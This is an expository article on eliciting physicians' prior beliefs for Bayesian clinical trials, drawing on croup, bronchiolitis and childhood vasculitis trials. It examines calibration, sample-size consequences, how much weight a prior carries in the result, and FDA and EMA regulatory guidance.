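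### Remote designs with more individual attention

Trial teams can combine a live remote session with a form that experts complete alone. In the African foodborne-disease panels, each expert had a video interview of 60 to 90 minutes, then two weeks to answer the remaining questions at home. After the seed questions, the interviewer worked through one of the real questions with the expert. The spreadsheet for the rest flagged any answer whose low, middle and high values were out of order. There was no group discussion, so groupthink can't have influenced the answers.

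The individual answers were still poor. No expert reached a calibration score of 0.05, which means that each missed the truth on roughly four or more of the ten seed questions. Sapp and colleagues contrast this with an earlier US panel that met in person, where a large proportion of the experts were well calibrated, and they point to the remote format as an important difference between the two.

It was unusual for all 27 people on the African panels to fail. In an analysis of 322 experts from other studies, 27% passed the same threshold. If each panelist had had that chance of passing, the probability of all 27 failing would be about 1 in 5,000. But that calculation assumes that they failed independently. All three panels answered the same ten questions, so a few questions with surprising answers would have lowered everyone's score. The two studies also differed in their experts and subject,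 so the comparison is weak evidence against video.

The elbow-replacement team held its private video sessions before the group met. This order seems good because the facilitator can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the group. Watts and colleagues showed the surgeons each other's curves without names. The facilitator also had an equal-weight average of the seven curves but did not show it to the surgeons. If the discussion had produced a much narrower distribution than that average, the facilitator would have had a reason to challenge it.

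The surgeons were less certain as a group than most of them had been alone. They were estimating the median pain score a year after a total elbow replacement, on a scale from 0 to 50. The middle half of the consensus distribution was 6.2 points wide, compared with an average of 4.6 for the individual surgeons, only one of whom had a wider middle half than the consensus. For the difference in pain between the two operations, the middle half was also wider for the consensus, at 7.4 points compared with an individual average of 4.7. Two surgeons had expected no difference and one had expected ten points, so a wide consensus seems right.

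The widening may come partly from a change in the question. The surgeons gave quartiles when working alone, but as a group they gave the probabilities that the score would be below 10, 16 and 20, values the facilitator had picked. Watts and colleagues still list groupthink as a possible limitation. One of the seven surgeons works at the facilitator's hospital and had tested the procedure beforehand, which may have made open disagreement harder.

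Watts and colleagues don't report how long the sessions took. If all eight lasted an hour, each surgeon would have spent two hours on calls, half an hour more than a croup physician. The facilitator and the note-taker would together have spent 16 hours on seven surgeons, about as much staff time as the croup team's three sessions took for twelve physicians.

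## How elicited priors compare with published evidence and with trial results

Agreement among twelve physicians or seven surgeons matters only if their shared answer is close to the truth. Statisticians can compare an elicited prior with earlier studies or with the results of the subsequent trial. Comparing it with earlier studies is quick, but means little if the physicians have already read them.

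### The croup prior and the papers the physicians had read

Jiang and colleagues compared their pooled prior with a 2019 trial of the same two doses of dexamethasone and with a 2023 Cochrane review of steroids for croup.

| | Usual dose | Lower dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited prior, median | 6.4% | 8.2% | 1.5 points |
| Elicited prior, mean | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2019 trial | 5.9% | 8.8% | 2.9 points |
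| Cochrane review | 19% | 21% | 2 points |

The review's rates are much higher because it also counted visits to family doctors, so only the difference it found between the doses can be compared. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the similarities show that their prior is reliable.

That conclusion is too strong. The physicians had read both papers before the workshops, so an estimate near 6% may only mean that a physician remembered the trial. Between the two rounds, the average of the physicians' means also moved towards the trial's figures for both doses. This could have happened because colleagues quoted the paper or because the physicians understood the question better.

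For the usual dose, however, nine of the physicians' twelve final means were above the trial's 5.9%. This is partly because a beta curve for a rare outcome has a mean above its most likely value, but some physicians clearly expected more return visits than the trial had found.

The comparison was also a weak test because the pooled prior was so wide. For the usual dose, a beta distribution with that prior's mean and spread has a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 24%, which includes almost any rate a croup study might report. It even includes the review's 19%, which measured something else.

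One physician pointed out that the meta-analysis could have served as the prior. Jiang and colleagues reply that only three studies compare these doses, which may make the pooled estimate imprecise. They add that each study took place at a single hospital, whereas their physicians came from several and could allow for differences between settings. Because the physicians had read the evidence, the elicited prior already combined it with their experience.

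The first part of this reply isn't convincing on its own. Three studies give a poor estimate of the variation between trials, but a meta-analytic prior can allow for that by being wide, and the elicited prior for the usual dose carries only as much information as data from 18 children. The point about single hospitals is better, although a panel of Canadians and Americans can only guess at return rates in Australia and New Zealand, where the trial will also run. Jiang and colleagues could have computed the meta-analytic prior as well and shown the two side by side, so that readers could see what the physicians added to the published evidence.

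### A published benefit that the bronchiolitis experts doubted

The bronchiolitis experts had also read the key trial, but they did not adopt its result. *Epinephrine and dexamethasone in children with bronchiolitis* (2009) reports on 800 infants in Canadian emergency departments, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of four groups:

| Treatment | Admitted to hospital within 7 days |
|---|---|
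| Epinephrine and dexamethasone | 17.1% |
| Epinephrine alone | 23.7% |
| Dexamethasone alone | 25.6% |
| Placebo | 26.4% |

The relative risk, meaning the admission rate on the combination divided by the rate on placebo, was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.95). The P value was 0.02 before adjustment for multiple comparisons and 0.07 after.

Lan and colleagues included this trial in the reading they sent out, yet most of their 15 physicians expected only a slightly lower admission rate with the combination.

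The physicians had good reasons for caution. In his slides for a talk, *Prevention of admission for bronchiolitis*, Stuart Dalziel, a member of the BIPED team, lists several reasons why the 2009 result had not changed practice. The finding was exploratory, the dose of dexamethasone was large, neither drug was routine in Australasia or Europe, and the trial's definition of bronchiolitis did not apply in other countries. The guideline he shows recommends strongly against each drug.

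Infants in the 2009 trial received up to 4 mg of dexamethasone per kilogram over six days, but infants in BIPED receive 1.2 mg per kilogram over two, less than a third of that dose. A physician might therefore expect a smaller benefit in BIPED. Supporters of elicitation say only people who know the treatment can make this kind of correction.

Published evidence also supports a cautious estimate, if it includes more than the one striking trial. *The probability of reducing hospitalization rates for bronchiolitis with epinephrine and dexamethasone* (Dong, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) is a Bayesian reanalysis of the 2009 data in which several members of the BIPED team took part. One of its priors came entirely from earlier randomised trials in infants with bronchiolitis. That prior had a median relative risk of 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale. Updating it with the 2009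 data gave a relative risk of 0.77 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.96).

For that prior, Dong and colleagues included trials of a steroid alone or of a drug similar to epinephrine alone, and made the debatable assumption that drugs of the same class work about equally well. But the two drugs are combined because they are thought to strengthen each other's effects, and a trial of one drug cannot show that.

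*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy and Safety of Combined Epinephrine*, which looked only at the combination, found four trials that reported admissions. Only the 2009 trial found a significant reduction. The other three found no difference, but they compared the combination with other active treatments, such as epinephrine alone, so they provide little evidence of how it compares with placebo.

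### What BIPED could settle

BIPED finished recruitment and follow-up in January 2025. According to its analysis plan, *A randomised controlled trial comparing epinephrine and dexamethasone to placebo* (Heath, Rios and colleagues, 2025), the team expected to close the database to changes by the end of September that year. No results seem to have been published as of early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the physicians' priors or the 2009 trial came closer to BIPED's result.

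The two sources do make different predictions. The plan's simulations assume that about 35% of infants would be admitted without the drugs. On that assumption, the published evidence predicts the following:

| Evidence | Relative risk | Admissions per 100 infants given both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before 2009 | 0.89 | 31 |
| The 2009 trial alone | 0.65 | 23 |
| Both combined | 0.77 | 27 |

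The physicians' "slight" reduction sounds closest to the first row, though Lan and colleagues describe the pooled rates only in words and curves.

Even a trial of this size may not distinguish between these predictions. If BIPED, with 410 infants in each arm, found a relative risk of 0.80, its 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.98. The lower end of that interval just reaches the 2009 estimate, and the other two estimates fall inside it. A result near 0.95 would be evidence against the 2009 estimate, but it could not show whether the physicians had predicted better than a meta-analysis of all the trials.

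Heath and colleagues will use the elicited prior for the main analysis and repeat the analysis with a minimally informative prior. They do not plan to use a prior built from published trials, but adding one afterwards would be simple because Dong and colleagues report theirs in full and Lan and colleagues offer their pooled curves on request.

### Experts' hopes and what the trials found

Very few elicited priors have been compared with their trial's result, too few to say how often physicians are too optimistic. Sample-size calculations are a much larger record of what investigators hoped for, because planners have to state the benefit they want to detect. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic et al., 2011) compared those planned benefits with the results of 359 cancer trials run by US cooperative groups. About one trial in six found a benefit that matched the plan.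 The median ratio of expected to observed effect was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive trials. A ratio of 1.34 corresponds roughly to hoping for a hazard ratio of 0.67 and finding 0.90.

These figures probably overstate how optimistic physicians would be in an elicitation. Planners have an incentive to assume a large benefit, whatever they believe, because the trial then needs fewer patients and is easier to fund. Physicians giving a prior don't have this incentive unless the trial is their own.

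In many exercises, the experts have a stake in the trial. *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* reports that nearly all the paediatricians in the ODYSSEY elicitation were researchers enrolling children in that trial or in other studies of HIV in children. The ODYSSEY statisticians took the useful precaution of interviewing them before anyone had the results for older children, so that those results could not influence the opinions and then enter the analysis a second time as data. The croup team, by contrast, asked for opinions after the results of the 2019 trial were available.

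Elicited priors are not always optimistic. The bronchiolitis physicians, for example, expected less benefit than had been published. Physicians who have just discussed why a treatment may fail might be less optimistic than planners choosing a target effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### MYPAN, an adult trial and eleven children

The MYPAN physicians gave their opinions before they saw the most relevant data, so their exercise is a better check on elicited priors than the croup exercise. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion* describes the steps they followed.

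By the morning of the second day, the group had agreed on most likely remission rates of 70% on cyclophosphamide and 65% on mycophenolate. The facilitators then described MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients, 132 of them adults, with a related inflammation of the blood vessels. Before seeing any results, each physician answered a second questionnaire about how remission rates in MYCYC would relate to those in children with polyarteritis nodosa, and the group agreed on an answer.

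Only then did the facilitators reveal that 74% of MYCYC patients had gone into remission on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate. The statisticians combined these data with the first day's prior, discounting them according to the group's answer about relevance:

| | Opinion alone | With the MYCYC data |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely rate, cyclophosphamide | 70% | 74% |
| Most likely rate, mycophenolate | 65% | 71% |
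| Weight of the cyclophosphamide prior | 5 patients | 17 patients |
| Weight of the prior on how the drugs compare | 39 per arm | 48 per arm |

MYCYC had 70 patients in each arm, but its data added the equivalent of only 12 patients to the cyclophosphamide prior and 9 per arm to the comparison. The physicians gave each adult with a related disease between an eighth and a sixth of the weight of a child with this one. Readers can see that discount and dispute it. This is harder for croup, because each physician privately combined the papers with their own experience.

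After the results appeared, the facilitators invited the physicians to revise their view of how the two trials were related. This is a weakness of the procedure, because physicians who disliked the results could then have decided that adults were less relevant than they had first said.

The MYCYC figures also changed. *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis* gives the published remission rates as 61% on cyclophosphamide and 67% on mycophenolate, well below the unpublished rates the physicians saw. A different definition of remission or later checks of the data could explain the gap. In a rough calculation, adding 12 patients with a 74% remission rate to the group's own prior for cyclophosphamide, Beta(3.6, 2.11), gives a most likely value of 73%, close to the group's 74%. Adding 12 patients with a 61% rate instead gives 63%.

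The physicians' unaided opinion was 9 percentage points above the published figure for cyclophosphamide and 2 points below it for mycophenolate. They had thought mycophenolate was probably the worse drug, but its published figure was 6 points higher, though the 90% interval for the difference ran from 7.5 points lower to 19 points higher. They did respectably for people predicting a trial in a different disease, and their stated uncertainty about cyclophosphamide, from 30% to 91%, easily included the published figure.

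The MYPAN trial itself reached only eleven of its planned 40 children. Brogan, Arch and colleagues (2021), in *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, report remission in four of five children on cyclophosphamide and four of six on mycophenolate. Here is the prior before and after these data:

| | Prior, with 90% interval | Posterior, with 90% interval |
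|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 74% (51% to 86%) | 75% (57% to 86%) |
| Mycophenolate | 71% (45% to 85%) | 71% (51% to 83%) |

Brogan and colleagues combined prior opinion with the trial data and concluded that remission rates on the two drugs are similar. Almost all the support for that conclusion comes from the prior, which for this comparison was equivalent to data from 48 patients per arm, while the trial had five or six per arm.

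With only eleven children, the good match between prior and data does not confirm that the physicians were right. If the true remission rate on cyclophosphamide were 50%, there would still be a 19% chance of at least four of five children going into remission. If it were 90%, there would be a 41% chance of at least one of the five not going into remission. Eight remissions among all eleven children are compatible with an overall rate from about 39% to 94%.

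Elicited priors for rare diseases are generally hard to check against trial results. Trialists elicit them because the trial will be small, and a small trial can't show whether the prior was accurate. Priors for common conditions such as croup are easier to check, but trials in those conditions need them less.

### How to compare the two kinds of prior fairly

A fair comparison would need an elicited prior and a meta-analytic prior for the same quantity in the same trial, both fixed before the result was known. It would need many such trials, because any one result can favour the worse method by luck.

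Priors can be compared with trial results by measuring coverage, the share of trials whose results fall inside the range predicted from the prior. The prior describes the true effect, but a trial's estimate also contains chance error, so the statistician has to add the two variances to calculate that range. For example, the prior that Dong and colleagues built from the earlier bronchiolitis trials had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale, and the 2009 trial's standard error was about 0.19, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.24. The 95% prediction interval for the trial's reported relative risk was therefore 0.55 to 1.43, and the actual result, 0.65, fell inside it.

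Coverage alone would favor vague priors. The croup prior, for instance, is so wide that almost any result would fall within its interval. The comparison therefore also needs a proper score, one on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which depends on the height of the predictive curve at the observed result. A narrow curve in the right place scores well, a wide one less well, and a narrow one in the wrong place very badly.

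Dong and colleagues also analysed the 2009 data with several invented priors representing enthusiastic and sceptical clinicians. These are convenient for showing how the score works. The table gives the height of each prior's predictive curve, on the log scale, at the trial's estimate of 0.65:

| Prior | Median relative risk | Height at the result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.80 | 1.15 |
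| Strongly enthusiastic | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Built from earlier trials | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Moderately sceptical | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Strongly sceptical | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Minimally informative | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All six priors pass the coverage test, but their scores differ. The moderately enthusiastic prior scores slightly better than the strongly enthusiastic one because it is more precise, even though its median is further from the result. The minimally informative prior scores by far the worst, since it spreads its probability over effects that no drug could have. Dong and colleagues chose the enthusiastic and sceptical priors long after the trial was over, so the ranking isn't evidence about real clinicians. If the 2009 trial overestimated the benefit, as surprising results often do, priors that share its error get better scores, and only a larger number of trials would correct for that.

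About 20 trials would be enough to expose severe overconfidence. If a method's 95% ranges contain 95% of results, four or more of the 20 results would fall outside them less than 2% of the time. If the ranges contain only 65% of results, this would happen about 96% of the time. Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. If the ranges contain 85% of results, four or more would fall outside only about a third of the time. Finding out which of two reasonably good methods scores better would probably take far more trials.

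Nobody seems to have compared elicited and meta-analytic priors in this way. Researchers can test meta-analytic priors on past trials by leaving the latest trial out of each Cochrane review and predicting its result from the others. The same test doesn't work for physicians, who may already know how the latest trial turned out. There are also few elicited priors to test, since the systematic review by Marks and colleagues found only one completed Bayesian trial that reported a formal elicitation.

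Researchers could compare elicited and meta-analytic priors with trial results without waiting for more Bayesian trials. They could choose 20 ordinary trials due to report within a year or two, elicit a prior for each from physicians who are not involved, and build a meta-analytic prior for each at the same time. The trials would not need to use either prior. Giving half the physicians for each trial the published papers beforehand would also show how much the reading affects the elicited priors. The study would need perhaps ten physicians per trial for 90 minutes each, or about 300 hours in total.

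## How much the choice of prior changes a trial

A trial team uses its prior to choose the number of patients and later to analyse the results. In BIPED, the bronchiolitis trial, replacing a uniform prior with the physicians' opinions cut the planned number of patients by a third. In the croup trial, the physicians' prior will have almost no influence on the final result, whatever the trial finds.

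### 410 infants per arm or 610

Lan and colleagues chose BIPED's size with the average length criterion, which asks how precise the answer will be instead of how likely the trial is to succeed. They wanted the 95% credible interval for the difference in admission rates to be shorter than nine percentage points on average. The calculation runs like this:

1. Draw an admission rate for each arm from the prior.
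2. Simulate a trial with those two rates and, say, 400 infants per arm.
3. Update the prior with the simulated data and measure the length of the 95% interval for the difference.
4. Repeat this 1,500 times and average the lengths.
5. Try larger trials, five more infants per arm at a time, and take the smallest one whose average is under nine points.

With the elicited prior, the team needed 410 infants per arm, which it raised to 432 because it expected to lose track of 5% of them. With a uniform (flat) prior, it would have needed 610 per arm to meet the same target. If the team enrolled 610 per arm and kept the elicited prior, the average interval would fall below eight points.

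The saving of 200 infants per arm reflects more than the information the physicians supplied, because the prior also decides which rates get simulated in step 1. An interval for a difference is longest when the rates are near 50%, and a uniform prior simulates many trials in which half or more of the infants go into hospital. Those trials need a lot of patients, and nobody expects them to happen. Spreading the simulated rates evenly and taking no information from the prior gives almost exactly 610.

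The saving may therefore come mostly from the rates the physicians expected, which is a concern if they were wrong. Suppose BIPED found the same rates as the 2009 trial, 26.4% on placebo and 17.1% on the combination. Without help from the prior, an interval nine points wide would take about 640 infants per arm, and 410 per arm would give an interval about 11 points wide. If 35% of infants on placebo and 31% on the drugs were hospitalized, 410 per arm would give an interval about 13 points wide, and narrowing it to nine would take about 840 per arm. To make up the difference, the prior would have to add as much information as hundreds of infants per arm, which 15 physicians who disagreed widely probably can't supply.

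It is also hard to tell from a nine-point interval whether the trial will reach a conclusion. BIPED will declare the drugs superior if the posterior probability that they reduce admissions exceeds 99%. (The paper prints this rule with the arms reversed, so that the drugs would succeed by increasing admissions.) With a nine-point interval, the estimated reduction must be at least about 5.3 percentage points to pass the threshold. Lan and colleagues therefore calculated the relative predictive power, which is the chance of declaring superiority divided by the prior probability that the drugs are superior, and found it was 90%. For example, if the physicians gave the drugs a 70% chance of being better, the trial would have a 63% chance of declaring them superior.

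That 90% is probably too high, because the team pooled the physicians' opinions separately for each arm. If one physician expects 10% of infants to be admitted with or without the drugs and another expects 40% either way, neither believes the drugs have any benefit. Yet a quarter of the simulated trials would draw 40% for placebo and 10% for the drugs, a 30-point benefit that almost any trial would detect. The croup team's joint prior was meant to avoid this problem.

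### Simulating the croup trial

The croup trial only has to show that the lower dose isn't much worse, so its sample size depends on the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues describe drawing a pair of return rates from the joint prior, simulating the children's outcomes, and updating a prior for the difference between the doses with those outcomes. A simulated trial succeeds if at least 95% of the posterior probability lies below the non-inferiority margin of four percentage points. The assurance for a given sample size is the share of 1,000 simulated trials that succeed.

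They also simulated trials in which the lower dose was worse by exactly the margin, and required that no more than 5% of those trials succeed.

Assurance cannot exceed the prior probability that the true gap is under four points, which is roughly 60% to 65% under the published prior. The team aimed for 80% of that maximum, so a trial planned this way would have only about an even chance of showing that the lower dose is non-inferior. Telling a funder that the trial has "80% relative assurance" makes it sound much more likely to succeed than it is.

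The results section describes a different calculation, in which every simulated trial used return rates of 6.44% and 8.19%, the medians of the prior. With fixed rates, the true gap is always 1.75 percentage points and the maximum assurance is 100%, so 80% of the maximum is the same as 80% power in a conventional trial. The physicians' uncertainty about the rates then does not affect the sample size.

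Jiang and colleagues also do not say whether the 1,850 children are the whole trial or one arm. By a rough calculation with the fixed rates, the trial would have an 84% chance of success with 1,850 children per arm and a 58% chance with 1,850 in total, which suggests that the figure is per arm. If the simulations drew rates from the prior instead, it is harder to tell which reading is right. A trial of 3,700 children costs far more than one of 1,850, so the team should settle this in the protocol.

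Even with fixed rates, the planners have to decide which summary of the prior to use. The medians give about 1,650 children per arm for 80% power. The means, 8.0% and 10.0%, come from the same twelve opinions but give about 2,480, which is 50% more. The number rises even though the gap between the means is slightly larger, because higher rates vary more.

### The margin matters more than the prior

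The margin came from the team's December 2025 survey of 60 physicians at the 11 hospitals that may join the trial. The team asked them to consider 100 children with croup, eight of whom would return after the usual dose, and to say how many more returns they would accept to prescribe the lower dose routinely. The median answer was four.

Only two physicians answered four. Twenty answered two, ten answered five and seventeen gave answers between eight and fifteen, so opinion was split between those who would accept very little loss and those who would accept a lot. The median falls between the two groups. If two of the physicians who chose five had chosen two instead, the margin would have been three.

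The table shows how that would affect the trial. It uses the fixed rates, an 80% chance of success and a conventional calculation, so the figures are approximate.

| Margin, in percentage points | Physicians who chose it | Children needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 134,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,650 |
| 5 | 10 | 790 |
| 8 | 6 | 210 |

The size changes so quickly because halving the distance between the margin and the expected gap of 1.75 points quadruples the number of children needed. The most popular answer, a margin of 2 points, would make the trial impossibly large. The mean answer, 5.0 points, would halve the number of children.

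So a single survey question affected the trial's size more than three workshops did. The question's wording also leaned towards a generous margin. It told physicians that pilot work suggested the lower dose had fewer adverse events, including pneumonia, sepsis and gastrointestinal bleeding, and was similarly effective, which is what the trial is meant to test.

The margin is a value judgement about how many extra return visits are worth a lower risk of side effects, so the physicians' median answer doesn't estimate a true value. But the trial has to persuade these same physicians. Twenty-nine of the 60 would accept fewer than four extra returns, and a finding of non-inferiority with a four-point margin might not change what those 29 prescribe. The team could report the probability that the gap is below each margin the physicians chose, letting readers apply their own.

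### The prior's share of the final result

The croup prior for the difference between the doses has a standard deviation of 7.42 points. For trials of various sizes, the table weights this prior and the trial data by 1 divided by their variances. The calculations assume the median return rates and normal distributions.

| Children per arm | Standard error of the trial's estimate | Prior's share of the result |
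|---|---|---|
| 1,850 | 0.9 points | 1.3% |
| 925 | 1.2 points | 2.6% |
| 100 | 3.7 points | 20% |
| 20 | 8.2 points | 55% |

The prior therefore has under 3% of the weight whether 1,850 is the total or the number per arm. If the trial found a gap of three points with 925 children per arm, the prior would move the estimate to 2.97. The approximation slightly understates the prior's influence, because the curve the team fitted has a sharper peak than a normal distribution. Near that peak, the prior's share of the weight could reach about 8%, which would still move the estimate by only about a tenth of a point. A uniform prior would lead to practically the same conclusion, and a prior from the published trials most likely would too, unless the result fell very close to the margin.

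In the last row, the same opinions account for more than half of the result in a trial of 40 children. MYPAN planned to enrol 40, and its prior on how the two drugs compare carried as much information as 48 patients per arm. Even with full recruitment, that prior would have had about 70% of the weight.

Suppose, for example, that 18 of 20 children had gone into remission on mycophenolate and 12 of 20 on cyclophosphamide. Those data alone would give about a 98% probability that mycophenolate is better. Combining them with the physicians' prior, which slightly favoured cyclophosphamide, would lower that probability to roughly 74%. Many clinicians would switch drugs at 98%, but few would at 74%.

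Whether the 74% is more accurate depends on whether the physicians' opinions deserved the weight of 48 patients per arm. If they did, the prior rightly protected children from a chance result in a small trial, but if the physicians were overconfident, it hid a real advantage. The data from the 40 children can't show which happened, because the prior outweighs them.

Readers could at least see how much of the prior they have to believe to accept the result. In this example, the result would fall below a 95% threshold for success once the prior carried the weight of about six patients per arm. A clinician can probably judge whether fifteen specialists know as much as a trial of twelve children would show, but would find it harder to judge a full probability distribution. For small trials, this calculation seems as important to publish as the prior itself.

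### One prior for planning, another for analysis

Trialists can use physicians' opinions to plan a trial and still analyse the results with a more cautious prior. The drug company GSK has made the planning step routine. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) reports that the company elicited priors for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Its teams use these priors to calculate assurance, the probability that the next trial will succeed, for investment boards. They also use them to compare sample sizes and rules for stopping early.

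Using separate priors to plan and analyse a trial makes sense when the experts have a stake in the drug. Dallow and colleagues found that the people who know most about a drug are often its project team or physicians who want the trial to go ahead. Where data are sparse, experts tend to describe the effect they hope to see. A company that plans a trial with an over-optimistic prior loses its own money if the trial fails, but using the same prior in the analysis also biases the result that others read.

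Some of the optimism in experts' priors comes from the shape of the curve. An expert may think that a drug could do nothing but is very unlikely to do harm. A single-peaked curve near zero would give too much probability to harmful effects, so the expert shifts it towards benefit. Dallow and colleagues often let experts give a prior with two peaks instead, one of them at no effect.

The choice of prior can change a trial's assurance considerably. Suppose experts see a 40% chance that a drug does nothing and a 60% chance that it adds about 10 points to the response rate, with a standard deviation of three points. If a trial can measure the effect with a standard error of three points, its assurance is about 51%. If the experts express the same view as a single bell curve centred on eight points with a standard deviation of four, the assurance rises to about 66%. That difference could decide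 whether an investment board approves the trial.

Elicitation can also change a trial's design. In one GSK session about a planned study in children, an outside expert pointed out that the drug was unlikely to help the patients the team meant to enrol and more likely to help children whose disease was less well controlled. The others agreed, and the group gave its priors for that population instead. The change of population probably improved the trial more than any adjustment to its size could have.

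There are good arguments against separating the priors. If physicians' opinions are a fair summary of what is known, ignoring them in the final analysis wastes information that is hard to replace by recruiting more patients when the disease is rare. With a flat prior and 20 children per arm, the 95% interval for the difference between the MYPAN drugs would extend about 28 percentage points either side of the estimate. With an interval that wide, the trial could not have distinguished a much better drug from a much worse one, and there would have been little reason to run it.

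Using different priors to plan and analyze a trial can also make the plan inconsistent. BIPED's 410 infants per arm reach the nine-point target for interval length with the elicited prior in both the simulations and the analysis. A team that planned with that prior and then dropped it from the analysis would get a longer interval than it had promised. The sample size has to come from simulations that use the same analysis prior as the trial.

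For a trial the size of BIPED or the croup trial, it is reasonable to use the elicited prior for both purposes and add an analysis with a minimally informative prior, as the BIPED team plans to do. In a small trial the two analyses may disagree, so the protocol should specify in advance which one will determine the trial's conclusion.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's January 2026 draft covers trials meant to support the approval of drugs and biological products. Comments closed on 13 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft is open to informative priors, particularly in children and rare diseases, but it mainly addresses priors based on earlier trials. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, whose main trial borrowed data from an earlier, smaller one.

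The FDA lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions among the possible sources of a prior, but it recommends formal elicitation only for deciding how much to rely on outside data, and it asks companies to consult the agency first. It also says borrowed information should typically include data on individual patients. A physician's estimate of a remission rate comes with no patient records for a reviewer to examine, so a company proposing a prior like MYPAN's would have a lot to justify.

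Several of the FDA's other requests would affect an elicitation directly:

- Companies should describe any source they left out and why. The croup team would have to explain why it used opinion in place of the meta-analysis, which it does in its paper.
- They should show that they did not select information that favours the drug, which for an elicitation would have to include how they picked the experts.
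- It can help to decide how much to borrow before seeing the results of the earlier trials. The MYPAN physicians did something close to this when they judged the relevance of the adult trial before learning what it had found.

An informative prior can also change the standard for success. Conventional approval trials keep the chance of a false positive at 2.5%. If a Bayesian trial borrows outside information, the FDA may agree to judge it by the posterior probability that the drug works. The prior then has to summarize existing evidence accurately, because the trial has no separate limit on false positives to protect against a bad one.

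The FDA therefore wants companies to prepare for prior–data conflict, meaning results that would be surprising if the prior were right. It wants them to simulate trials in which the drug works less well than the prior predicts, including trials in which it does nothing, and report how often the analysis reaches the wrong conclusion. The agency notes that methods such as robust mixtures, which rely less on the prior when it disagrees with the data, can offer protection. Linear pooling of physicians' opinions also gives some protection, because the analysis puts more weight on a physician's curve when the data match it, but this fails if every physician is wrong in the same direction.

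Companies also have to repeat the main analysis with other reasonable priors and show the results for different amounts of borrowing. The draft suggests comparing the prior effective sample size with the size of the trial. For MYPAN, that would have meant comparing a prior worth 48 patients per arm with a trial of 20 per arm.

The regulatory affairs news service RAPS reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, worried that companies might find the expectations on priors, documentation and sensitivity analyses too burdensome. Most of that work takes statisticians' time but no extra patients, so it seems reasonable to expect it when a prior could decide the result.

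### Europe has yet to decide

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at an earlier stage. *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that the regulatory position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. The concept paper does not mention asking physicians for priors, though it notes that an older guideline on small populations refers to prior beliefs.

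It does raise the questions that matter most for elicited priors, including how much weight the prior carries compared with the trial's data and what to do when the two conflict. The possible requirements include "tipping point" analyses, which find how strong a prior has to be to change the conclusion, like the six patients per arm in the MYPAN example.

The EMA also lists using the same prior information more than once as a danger. The croup physicians had read the 2019 trial before giving their opinions, so the croup trial's posterior will contain some of that trial's evidence. If a later meta-analysis combines the posterior with the 2019 trial, it will count some of the evidence from the same children twice. The error would be tiny with a prior this weak, but it could be large in a rare disease. Publishing the croup trial's data separately from the posterior avoids the problem.

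At EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), speakers described a trial in which experts helped shape an analysis without estimating the treatment effect. The DINAMO trial tested two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, in children and adolescents. The effect of linagliptin was not statistically significant in the trial's own data. In a supplementary analysis that borrowed data from earlier studies, with experts judging how much weight those data should have, the probability that linagliptin works was 98.2%. Regulators may accept this role for physicians more easily than a prior made wholly of opinion, because the borrowed data were real and the weights could be challenged.

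Acceptance can still depend on the agency. Workshop participants discussed a case in which the FDA accepted a Bayesian result and the EMA did not. A company that wants approval in both the US and the EU has to satisfy the stricter agency, and for now it can find out what the EMA will accept only by asking about each trial.
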